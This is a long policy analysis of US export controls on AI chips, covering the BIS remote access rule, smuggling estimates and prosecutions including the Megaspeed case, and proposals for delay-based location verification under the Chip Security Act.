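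The argument with the most money at stake is about whether earlier deployments needed a licence. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about their legal status "significant but contestable". BIS presents the new control as a "logical extension" of existing ones, and writes that companies already needed a licence to export advanced chips "for" entities headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. If "for" covers chips that will be rented to those entities, a Malaysian company that bought chips to serve a Chinese tenant may have needed a licence all along.

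Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) warns that a data centre breaks the law if it knowingly buys chips that someone else exported without the right licence, even if the chips had already left the United States. That applies to a company even if it never rents to a Chinese customer again.

The broad reading looks weak. BIS had advised companies for 17 years that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and its May 2025 statement warned only about military and weapons uses. If every large rental to a Chinese company had already required a licence, BIS would have had little need for § 744.24 or for a 90-day period in which existing providers could apply. But few providers will want to test this in court, since BIS can cut off their supply of chips long before a judge decides.

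Officials also disagree about who is responsible for the rule. BIS attributes it to the Treasury and the National Security Council, although the rule has a BIS docket number and lists BIS staff as contacts. Shortly before its release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that Commerce was finishing it. Both accounts could be true if Commerce had a draft and the White House brought in others to complete it.

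The two departments were on bad terms. A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of acting too late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. President Trump acknowledged the tension, according to ABC News, and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Who wrote the text matters to companies mainly because BIS has to explain and enforce it, despite having publicly attributed it to other people. BIS officials may be slow to settle the unclear points if they have to consult the Treasury first.

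### The first weeks

Chinese AI companies started preparing before the rule came out. Reuters reported on 12 November that some had contacted data centres abroad about reserving capacity, and that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed doing the same. According to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026), they feared that the scandal around Nvidia's Jensen Huang would help the Remote Access Security Act pass Congress. Reservations may not have helped them much, because the 90-day period covers only data centres that were already providing the service.

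Some chip sellers have gone further than BIS requires. They have told neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, that they won't supply them if *any* of the capacity goes to Chinese companies, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia's own earlier policy was to refuse customers that rented more than half their GPUs to Chinese companies.

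The sellers' caution is understandable, because a seller could be liable if it knows that a data centre will exceed the limit, and it has no good way to monitor how many chips each tenant uses after the sale. A flat ban is simpler, but it means that a neocloud planning to buy more chips may in practice have to give up even small Chinese customers, who are allowed under § 744.24. The same goes for customers who only want to run a recommender system.

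Some operators are trying to sell chips that they bought for Chinese tenants. Stan reports that thousands of B300s have come onto the market and that data centres in Asia are now looking for American customers. The rental price of a B300 fell by about 7% in a month. The rule was only a week old by then, so earlier events such as Huang's resignation may explain part of the fall. Cheaper chips help developers elsewhere, at least while the surplus lasts.

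The supply of servers to Southeast Asia has also stopped. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to the four countries in the region for which a licence is now required. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers in the region that they can't deliver servers already on order. Banks have put loans for related projects on hold, probably because lenders that expected a Chinese tenant to pay rent for years now have to consider who will replace it.

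SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. The figure is a poor measure of § 744.24's own effect. Much of the disruption in Southeast Asia comes from the new licence requirement for chip shipments, which applies even if a data centre has no Chinese customers. Delayed projects may also still go ahead once BIS grants a licence or the operator finds another tenant. SemiAnalysis also estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, where a rule about foreign data centres has little effect on them.

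Beijing has threatened countermeasures. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese AI companies to do more of their training at home and more of their inference abroad. That would fit the rule well, since a company can spread inference across many small contracts but usually needs its training chips in one place. Training at home will be harder, because the companies would have to use Huawei's chips, the few H200s that Beijing lets in, or smuggled hardware.

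## Checking customers and tracing diverted chips

Whether a sale or rental needs a licence often depends on facts that only the customer knows for certain, such as who really controls the customer and whether it plans to keep the chips. Sellers and cloud providers therefore have to check what customers tell them. If the checks fail, or if the seller is part of the deception, investigators have to trace where the chips went.

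### What a seller has to check

BIS publishes a list of warning signs, or "red flags", in a supplement to the EAR. Most are older than AI chips and apply to any export. A seller should be suspicious if a buyer:

- has little business background, or orders goods that don't fit its line of business;
- offers cash for something that companies normally buy on credit;
- turns down routine installation, training or maintenance;
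- won't say whether it will use the goods itself or export them;
- gives a freight forwarder's address as the final destination.

In May 2025 BIS added guidance on AI chips, telling sellers to look more closely at customers that only started buying advanced chips after the controls began in October 2022, and at data centres that can't show they have the power, cooling and space for the chips they order.

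A seller has to ask about any warning sign it sees. If the customer has a good explanation, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise the seller should drop the deal or take it to BIS. A seller that sees no warning signs can generally rely on the customer's word.

For the headquarters test, the seller traces ownership up to the ultimate parent. Company registers show who holds the shares, but someone else may be in charge. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, belonged on paper to a Singaporean businessman. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) says that the Chinese company Alibaba rented chips from Megaspeed and reportedly lent it money, taking Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral. Reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and heard that most of the directors were in China.

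The data centre's capacity is easier to check. A thousand eight-chip H100 servers draw about 10 megawatts before cooling, so the seller can ask for the electricity contract or visit the site to see whether it has enough power. Grunewald describes a Bangkok company, OBON, that reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers. They would have needed more than 100 megawatts, and all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred, so anyone who calculated this before shipping would have had good reason to stop.

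The seller should also find out who will use the chips and for what, and make the buyer promise not to resell them without permission. Such promises get weaker with each intermediary. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that diversion was hard to control because it probably came from a "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*).

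CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that the US government certify chip distributors and require them to use approved shipping companies, which would report to BIS. Digital waybills would make the paperwork harder to forge. These measures should help while the chips are in transit, but a dishonest customer could still receive a properly documented shipment and later send it on to China.

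Checks therefore have to continue after delivery. A chip seller can count the installed servers and compare serial numbers. In future, it may be able to rely on location checks built into the chips. A cloud provider has to know who is logging in, who is paying, and whether a customer is passing the capacity on to someone else. Since November 2026, an overseas provider has also had to add up how much compute its Chinese customers have, because the remote access rule sets a threshold.

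### Identifying cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify all their foreign customers, much as banks do. Providers would have collected each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number, and the IP addresses it connected from. They would also have had to identify each account's ultimate owners, verify this information, and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same.

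A separate part of the proposal would have required providers to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal would also have let the department restrict or ban accounts from particular countries or customers.

The department took comments until April 2024 but had not issued a final rule when the Biden administration left office. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order that the reports on AI training were based on. The identity checks were based on a January 2021 order, so the department could still have gone ahead with them. In June 2026, members of Congress were still saying such checks were missing.

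The proposal would have given investigators names and payment records, but a Chinese company could have passed the checks by renting through a Singapore shell company with a local owner. It also covered only American providers and their resellers, whereas INF Tech used data centres in Indonesia and Tencent used a Japanese provider. Those two companies' rentals helped prompt the 2026 remote access rule.

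Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act, on 26 June 2026. The bill would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Existing law prevents providers from giving customer records to the government, so they may be afraid to report customers they suspect.

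Accounts of the bill differ on whether it would also require identity checks. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) reports that the bill's text requires know-your-customer rules, and Moolenaar said it would "require" companies to verify their users. Gottheimer stressed the legal clarity it would give companies that want to report. Both descriptions could be right if providers had to identify their customers but could choose whether to report them.

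The voluntary part removes a real obstacle, but providers don't have to report anything, and reporting a large customer loses them revenue. They may also have little to report, because a Chinese company can lawfully rent chips in Texas to train a chatbot. Providers would be looking mainly for military or weapons work, which a customer is unlikely to mention. Under the 2024 proposal, the government would have learned about some large training runs even if the provider suspected nothing.

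### How investigators find diverted chips

When a server crosses a border, the customs agencies on both sides should record it, so a mismatch between their figures can point to smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compares Chinese and Malaysian figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers imported from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion exported to China.

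A mismatch can also have innocent causes. Many countries leave goods in transit out of their export figures, so some of the gap could be servers with Nvidia's H20, which was legal to sell to China for much of this time. Nanos and colleagues found a far larger mismatch in China's reported server trade from Taiwan, which is 75 times what Taiwan reports. This is partly because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. Their better evidence is that server shipments from Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, about the price of an AI server and much more than that of an ordinary one.

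Investigators can also start with records from China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a report by the research group C4ADS, combines Chinese government records with company registers and Southeast Asian trade data to identify three likely routes for restricted chips, including purchases by universities. Sometimes buyers publish evidence themselves. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings in which the AI developer Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

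Informants know things that never appear in records. In 2024, journalists at The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of more than $100 million in completed deals, according to Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee. A 2025 bill from Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner would pay informants a share of the resulting fines. This looks like good value because smuggling a server takes a seller, a shipper and a buyer, any of whom could come forward.

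On-site checks are the most direct method, but smugglers have learned to prepare for them. Allen says some copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and stuck them on other machines before an inspection. In a similar case from 2026, prosecutors allege that the defendants used replica servers to satisfy US inspectors (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). These methods can fool an inspector who only reads labels. Smugglers would find it much harder to prepare for inspectors who arrive unannounced and switch the servers on, but BIS agents abroad usually need the host government's cooperation.

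### BIS's resources

BIS had a budget of about $191 million and fewer than 600 staff in the 2024 fiscal year. The United States exported about $2.1 trillion of goods in 2024, so BIS had roughly a dollar for every $11,000 of exports. Most of those goods needed no licence, but BIS also has to police some trade between foreign countries, which the export total leaves out. For a time, one BIS officer was responsible for checks in all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

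Congress has since given BIS more money, and enforcement brings in large penalties. Applied Materials' $252 million penalty was more than BIS's entire 2024 budget. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) report that export control penalties have increased eighteen-fold under President Trump. But penalties go to the Treasury, so they don't pay for more inspectors.

BIS has so few people that it tends to concentrate on particular places, and smugglers can move to others. Morales (2026), in *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia*, reports that they have turned to Europe since the November rule made it harder to send chips to Southeast Asia. An exporter usually needs no licence to sell an H100 to a German company, so BIS receives no application and has to rely heavily on the seller's own checks.

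### How many chips reached China

In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) made one of the first estimates of chip smuggling into China. It expected smugglers to bring in hundreds of controlled chips that year, or possibly a few thousand (CNAS, 2023). CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gave a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand for 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

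The later estimate comes from a probability model based on public evidence. One input was a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for controlled chips (CNAS 2025). The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS (2025) reasonably calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, since a dealer can advertise chips it doesn't have and two dealers can advertise the same ones.

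Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much compute was smuggled into China up to the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would supply the same compute). Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. Allowing for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI is 90% confident that the total is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute.

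SemiAnalysis compares the chips that factories ship with those that data centres outside China report. It estimates that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, measured by the electricity they use. Nanos and colleagues add that about $11 billion of the trade appears in public statistics for 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts the gigawatts to as many as 1.5 million GPUs.

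The table converts all of these to H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | Period | As published | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips; median about 140,000 | About the same |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million; median 660,000 | The same |
| Juniewicz | 2024–25, through Malaysia only | $3.2 billion gap | About 95,000 |
| Nanos and colleagues, power | To late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | About 1.0 to 1.9 million |
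| Nanos and colleagues, trade | 2026 | About $11 billion | About 220,000 to 550,000 |

The CNAS figure counts each chip as one H100, which makes it slightly too high because some of the chips were older A100s. The Malaysian figure assumes $33,800 a chip, the average for Megaspeed's purchases. The $11 billion would buy 27,500 eight-chip servers at $400,000 each. The lower figure for those servers counts their chips as H100s, and the higher figure counts them as B300s, which are about 2.5 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic.

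The lower gigawatt figure assumes H100s at 1.25 kilowatts each, plus a fifth more for cooling. The higher figure assumes racks of 72 GB300s, each rack drawing about 140 kilowatts, and adds nothing for cooling. The type of chip therefore makes almost a twofold difference, even if SemiAnalysis's power figure is exactly right.

The estimates are closer than they first seem. Adding the 2026 trade figure to Epoch AI's median gives 880,000 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents, near the bottom of the range for 1.5 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis's total may also include A800s and H800s that Chinese companies bought lawfully before October 2023, which would make the smuggled share smaller.

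The CNAS and Epoch AI estimates both rely on press reports, including some of the same ones, so they confirm each other less strongly than two independent counts would. The customs figures and supply-chain data are more independent. Together they make it very unlikely that smuggling still involves only a few thousand chips. A total of several hundred thousand H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 seems likely, but any more precise estimate depends mostly on assumptions about undetected smuggling.

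It is also fairly clear that smuggling is increasing. If the median estimates from CNAS and Epoch AI are both about right, smugglers moved around 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024. Some of that growth would come from faster chips rather than more shipments.

### Prosecutions

The Commerce and Justice departments counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations between President Trump's return to office and mid-November 2026. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) finds much the same method in four of the federal cases, with shell companies buying the chips and false paperwork hiding where they went.

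In August 2025, federal agents arrested two Chinese nationals in California for allegedly smuggling tens of millions of dollars of GPUs, according to GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025). In a bigger case in Texas, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. The Justice Department said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison.

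The largest case concerns servers worth $2.5 billion, according to *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (Viviani, 2026). In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, and two others with conspiring to divert servers to China. On 8 December they added Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman, to the case. They allege he financed the purchases, arranged the shipments to China and used his own companies to hide the real customers. The Justice Department says one of those companies makes parts for Chinese missile and radar systems.

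Liaw, an American citizen, is awaiting trial. Shao and another defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, are fugitives, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao is a citizen of China and Chang of Taiwan. Fugitives are a common difficulty in smuggling cases, because the people who arrange the last part of a shipment's journey are often in countries that won't extradite them.

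Other countries also prosecute chip smuggling. In Singapore, the head of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. Megaspeed was also an official Nvidia partner, so that status is a poor substitute for a seller's own checks.

### The Megaspeed case

A seller who knew the BIS guidance would have recognised several warning signs about Megaspeed. The company began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer. In March 2023 all its shares went to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company bearing the Chinese name of Alice Huang, who later ran Megaspeed. By November 2023 an entity owned by James Tan, a Singaporean, held all the shares, according to ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). Megaspeed's assets grew about 90-fold in a year, to almost $3 billion at the end of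 2024.

US officials suspect that Megaspeed sent some of its chips to China. Its rentals to Alibaba and other Chinese companies were generally legal at the time, as long as no Chinese company owned the chips or was Megaspeed's ultimate parent.

The main dispute is over how many chips are missing. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Grunewald reports that Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

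Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, and Huang said it had "counted every one". Nvidia has not published the number it found in those warehouses. Smugglers have fooled inspectors elsewhere, so a count that outsiders can't examine doesn't settle whether chips were diverted. It is also unclear why a cloud company would keep chips in a warehouse, since it earns nothing from servers it hasn't plugged in.

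Megaspeed denies smuggling. It said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of illicit transfers, and in November 2026 that it took US export law "extremely seriously". It has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to MPR News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). The company says Alice Huang left in August 2025. Singapore's authorities began investigating in February 2025. They suspected that she had played down her role but found too little evidence that she had committed a crime.

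The Commerce Department opened its own investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in the investigation.

Congress is asking how that handover happened. In August 2025 Nvidia's top lawyer emailed BIS investigators about the case and said that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had given permission, according to an unnamed official cited in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The investigators declined to meet. Hours after they forwarded the emails, Kessler reportedly told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Commerce later paused its work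 at the Justice Department's request.

That sequence could reflect improper pressure, but it could also be an ordinary handover, since a criminal investigation often takes priority over an administrative one. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to provide records by 1 December on Nvidia's contacts and the transfer of the case. The Republican chairs of three House committees had already invited Jensen Huang to a closed briefing on the risk to national security.

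Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November over his relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. The attorney general said that day that the Justice Department had not concluded whether she was a Chinese spy. The relationship matters for export controls because, while lobbying for chip sales to China, he had said there was no evidence of diversion. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. Citing input from senior US officials, it said his return "poses no national security risk" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia’s Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move*).

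The December indictment contains the first public charges linking Megaspeed to smuggling. Prosecutors allege that Shao and his co-defendants diverted servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, some of which had ties to the Chinese military. Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants, and the charges do not accuse Nvidia or Huang of taking part. No court has yet tested the allegations.

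BIS could act against Megaspeed without waiting for a trial. It added the company and six related firms to the Entity List on 23 November, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). This was 17 months after the on-site check. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed long before the listing, but until then BIS had given other suppliers no public warning.

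## Building location checks into chips

When US officials asked Nvidia where Megaspeed's chips were, Nvidia had to send people to data centres and warehouses to look. A location check can do part of this work over the network by timing how quickly a chip answers a message. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate the method as highly effective and less invasive than an inspection, and think companies could introduce it in about a year.

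### How a delay limits the distance

The check needs a trusted server, often called a landmark server, at a known place and a chip with a secret key in its hardware. The server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and how long the reply took. The signature shows which chip answered. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

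Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the challenge, the signal can have spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way:

maximum distance = 200 km/ms × (10 ms ÷ 2) = 1,000 km

If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China, because Hainan, the closest province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away.

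The chip is usually much closer than the maximum distance implied by its reply time, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. A chip in the next building could take 40 milliseconds to answer over a congested network. The check can therefore prove that a chip is near a server, but not that it is far from one. So a regulator has to ask each chip's owner to show that the chip is somewhere permitted, and treat a failure as a reason to investigate.

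Using more servers narrows the area where a chip could be. Singapore and Bangkok are about 1,430 kilometres apart. If a chip answers servers in both cities within 8 milliseconds, it must be within 800 kilometres of each. The only area that close to both is a strip across southern Thailand and the sea on either side, about 720 kilometres long and 170 kilometres wide at its widest.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes a more precise method, which converts each delay into an estimated distance and finds the place that best fits all the estimates. Unusual network conditions can make these estimates wrong. The maximum distance consistent with a delay depends only on how fast signals can travel, so it is a better basis for accusing somebody of a crime.

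How precisely a regulator needs to locate a chip depends on how close the border is. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a server there could confirm that a chip had not been moved across the border only if the chip responded in under about 1.5 milliseconds. Few chips would respond that quickly unless they were close to the server.

Even a perfect location check cannot identify who is using the chip. An H100 in Japan passes whether its user is in Osaka or Shanghai, so the check does little to enforce the remote access rule. The check also works only after the chip is installed and connected to a network. Avellar and Grunewald point out that it would miss diversion during shipping or storage, so it could not have located the Megaspeed chips that Nvidia says it found in warehouses.

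One proposal is to run timing checks continuously and send inspectors when something looks wrong. BIS would also pick exported chips at random by serial number and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy or similar office. A smuggler would have trouble getting a chip back from China in time, but the embassy would need staff who can recognise a replica.

### What the tests have found

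Engineers have built a rudimentary version of the timing check for the H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test on cloud GPUs that checked measured delays against the true site and 11 false ones around the world. The method accepted the true site and rejected nine of the false ones, which is good enough to catch many false claims, but it could not rule out the other two.

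In that work, one of the 169 measurement points that responded gave a physically impossible delay because its operator had registered it in the wrong place. The analysis excluded that reading, but a regulator would still want to run its own servers, or at least confirm the locations of the ones it uses.

Mobile networks could provide many more landmarks close to data centres, but their delays depend heavily on when the base station schedules each message. *5G CATS* (2026) proposes using a special low-latency 5G service, which reduced the variation in delay to 2.6 milliseconds in a simulation. Each millisecond of a round trip corresponds to about 100 kilometres, so this leaves an uncertainty of about 260 kilometres. The simulated check rejected every reply that had taken a 300-kilometre detour, but delays on a real network may be less predictable.

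### Nvidia's software

By December 2025, Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was in, according to *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. Customers could choose to install the software as an update. In its announcement that month, Nvidia presented it mainly as a way for data centres to monitor the temperature, power use and performance of their GPUs.

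The product, Fleet Intelligence, uses a small program on each server to send data to a cloud service. The service can also check that a GPU is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. According to Nvidia's technical description, this check works on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, can send monitoring data but don't support the check.

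On 30 November 2026, shortly before Jensen Huang testified to Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free. Nvidia is also appointing a compliance chief who will report to Huang and the board, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

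EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses both server data and network delays. That is a large deployment, but Megaspeed alone reportedly imported more chips than that. The requirement also applies only to cloud companies, and the shell companies in the smuggling prosecutions could pose as some other kind of business. Nvidia is also checking its own customers, so unless it shares the results with BIS, outsiders will have to take its word for them, as they do for its count of Megaspeed's chips.

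### The Chip Security Act

Congress may require some form of location checking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of the House version, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The original text of the House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported chips.

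The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version unanimously in March 2026. In June, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding the measure to the annual defence bill. His text gives the department a year and no longer insists on location technology. Exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism", which could be:

- regular audits at the buyer's site;
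- regular statements from an American-headquartered company, or another that the department trusts, that it still has all the chips under its control;
- timing checks through a trusted server.

The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might let an American cloud company in Japan certify its own chips while requiring a Malaysian neocloud to use timing checks.

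If the June text became law at the end of 2026, the department would have to report to Congress by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and finish them by the end of the year. It could add stronger mechanisms after a further assessment, due within two years of enactment. It would then have up to two more years to impose them, so they might not take effect until the end of 2030.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects to these long deadlines and to the word "periodic", which would allow audits that the owner can anticipate. She stresses that she is not a lawyer, but her point about audits is a good one, because prosecutors already allege that smugglers used replica servers to satisfy inspectors.

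The June text would also let the department keep a record of where each covered chip is and who is using it. This record could matter as much as the technology. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS's existing records cover shipments, not what is at each site now, and an inspector can't easily tell which chips are missing from a building without knowing which should be there.

The department could waive the requirements if they overburdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and if its other powers had failed to deal with foreign chips that escape the rules. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative case for the waiver.

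The defence bill text released on 8 December includes the act, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), which credits Huang's testimony with increasing support. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the banking committee, had approved the addition a few days earlier. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) says his was the last approval needed. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote that week. The bill was not yet law, and negotiators may have changed the June wording.

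### Licences, cluster limits and proof of computation

Some proposals would have the chip itself enforce a rule, for example through an operating licence that expires unless renewed. Before introducing the Chip Security Act, Foster planned to have regulators stop unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, but the act as drafted doesn't require this. Foster now intends to introduce a separate bill in 2027 requiring an advanced GPU to have a valid licence before it could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

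An expiring licence would partly make up for the lack of location checks in transit. A location check can't find a chip that a smuggler has disconnected, but the chip would be of little use in China if it stopped working when its licence ran out. However, errors in the check would do much more harm, because they could stop lawful chips from working. If the check accepted 99.9% of honest replies, about 100 chips in a lawful fleet of 100,000 would fail each daily check.

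*5G CATS* handles missed location checks with short "execution leases". A chip that misses a check stops computing until it passes the next one. An alternative design would erase the chip's key after one failure, which could permanently disable chips that had never moved. The lease is better, but a missed check would still delay a long training run. The evidence for the lease comes from a simulation, so it does not show that the design is ready for commercial data centres.

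A second idea is to let each chip exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of others. A buyer could then run models on a few dozen chips but could not combine thousands for a large training run. BIS's 2022 chip test relied on slower links for a similar purpose, and engineers worked around them. A strict limit on group size would be harder to work around, but it would do little to restrict inference, which can run on many small groups.

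The third is proof of what a chip has computed. During training, the hardware could regularly sign a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values. An inspector could later repeat the calculations for a few stretches of the run and see whether the results match. This could help a data centre show that it qualifies for the remote access rule's exemption for recommender systems. Nvidia's existing check can confirm that a chip is genuine and correctly configured, but not which model somebody trained on it.

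*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor, placed beside the AI chip, that could enforce many different rules. It would also make location checks more private, because the device could measure its own distance from a server and report only that it is in a permitted area. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a strong version of such a processor might make location checks unnecessary, because regulators could trust the rules to hold wherever the chip was.

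These 2025 papers treat cluster limits and proof of computation as designs and research questions. Timing checks are well ahead of both. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates them as highly feasible but two to four years away, while Avellar and Grunewald estimate about one year. Nvidia's deployment favours the shorter estimate for a basic check, but a version that resists a well-funded government could easily take longer.

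### Security and foreign trust

Opponents worry that a security feature controlled from outside would be a weakness. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* compares the act to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip that gave the US government a way to read protected messages. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a major design flaw in the chip, and only one commercial phone included it.

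The comparison doesn't fit a timing check well, because the check doesn't need access to the customer's data. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that experts told Reuters location verification is possible without compromising a chip's security. The comparison fits operating licences much better, because whoever controls the renewals can shut down another country's data centres. An attacker who breaks into the renewal system might be able to do the same.

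Supporters reply that the act rules out such powers, and the Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* states that it "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The June wording is weaker. It provides that nothing in the act may be read as *directing* the department to require a kill switch or a mechanism that meaningfully undermines cybersecurity, but it does not forbid the department to require one. Congress could easily settle the matter with a plain prohibition.

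Foreign customers may distrust the chips even if the mechanism is safe. At the end of July 2025, China's cybersecurity regulator asked Nvidia whether its H20 chips contained backdoors, meaning hidden ways around normal security controls. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Nvidia denied its products had backdoors allowing remote access or control, and said there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor".

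A few days later Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, confirmed that the administration was discussing "software or physical changes" to chips for better location tracking. He was talking about possible future measures, so this was not evidence of a backdoor in the H20. But his statement made Nvidia's assurances less convincing in China, where the government already had commercial reasons to steer buyers towards Huawei.

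The buyers whose trust matters most for location checks are outside China, in places such as Malaysia and the Gulf. They might accept a check if they got something in return. The June text calls for the department to consider looser export controls for chips with security mechanisms. A Malaysian data centre might well prefer regular timing checks to waiting for a licence, but it would have less reason to accept the checks if it still needed the licence.

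### Cost and chips already sold

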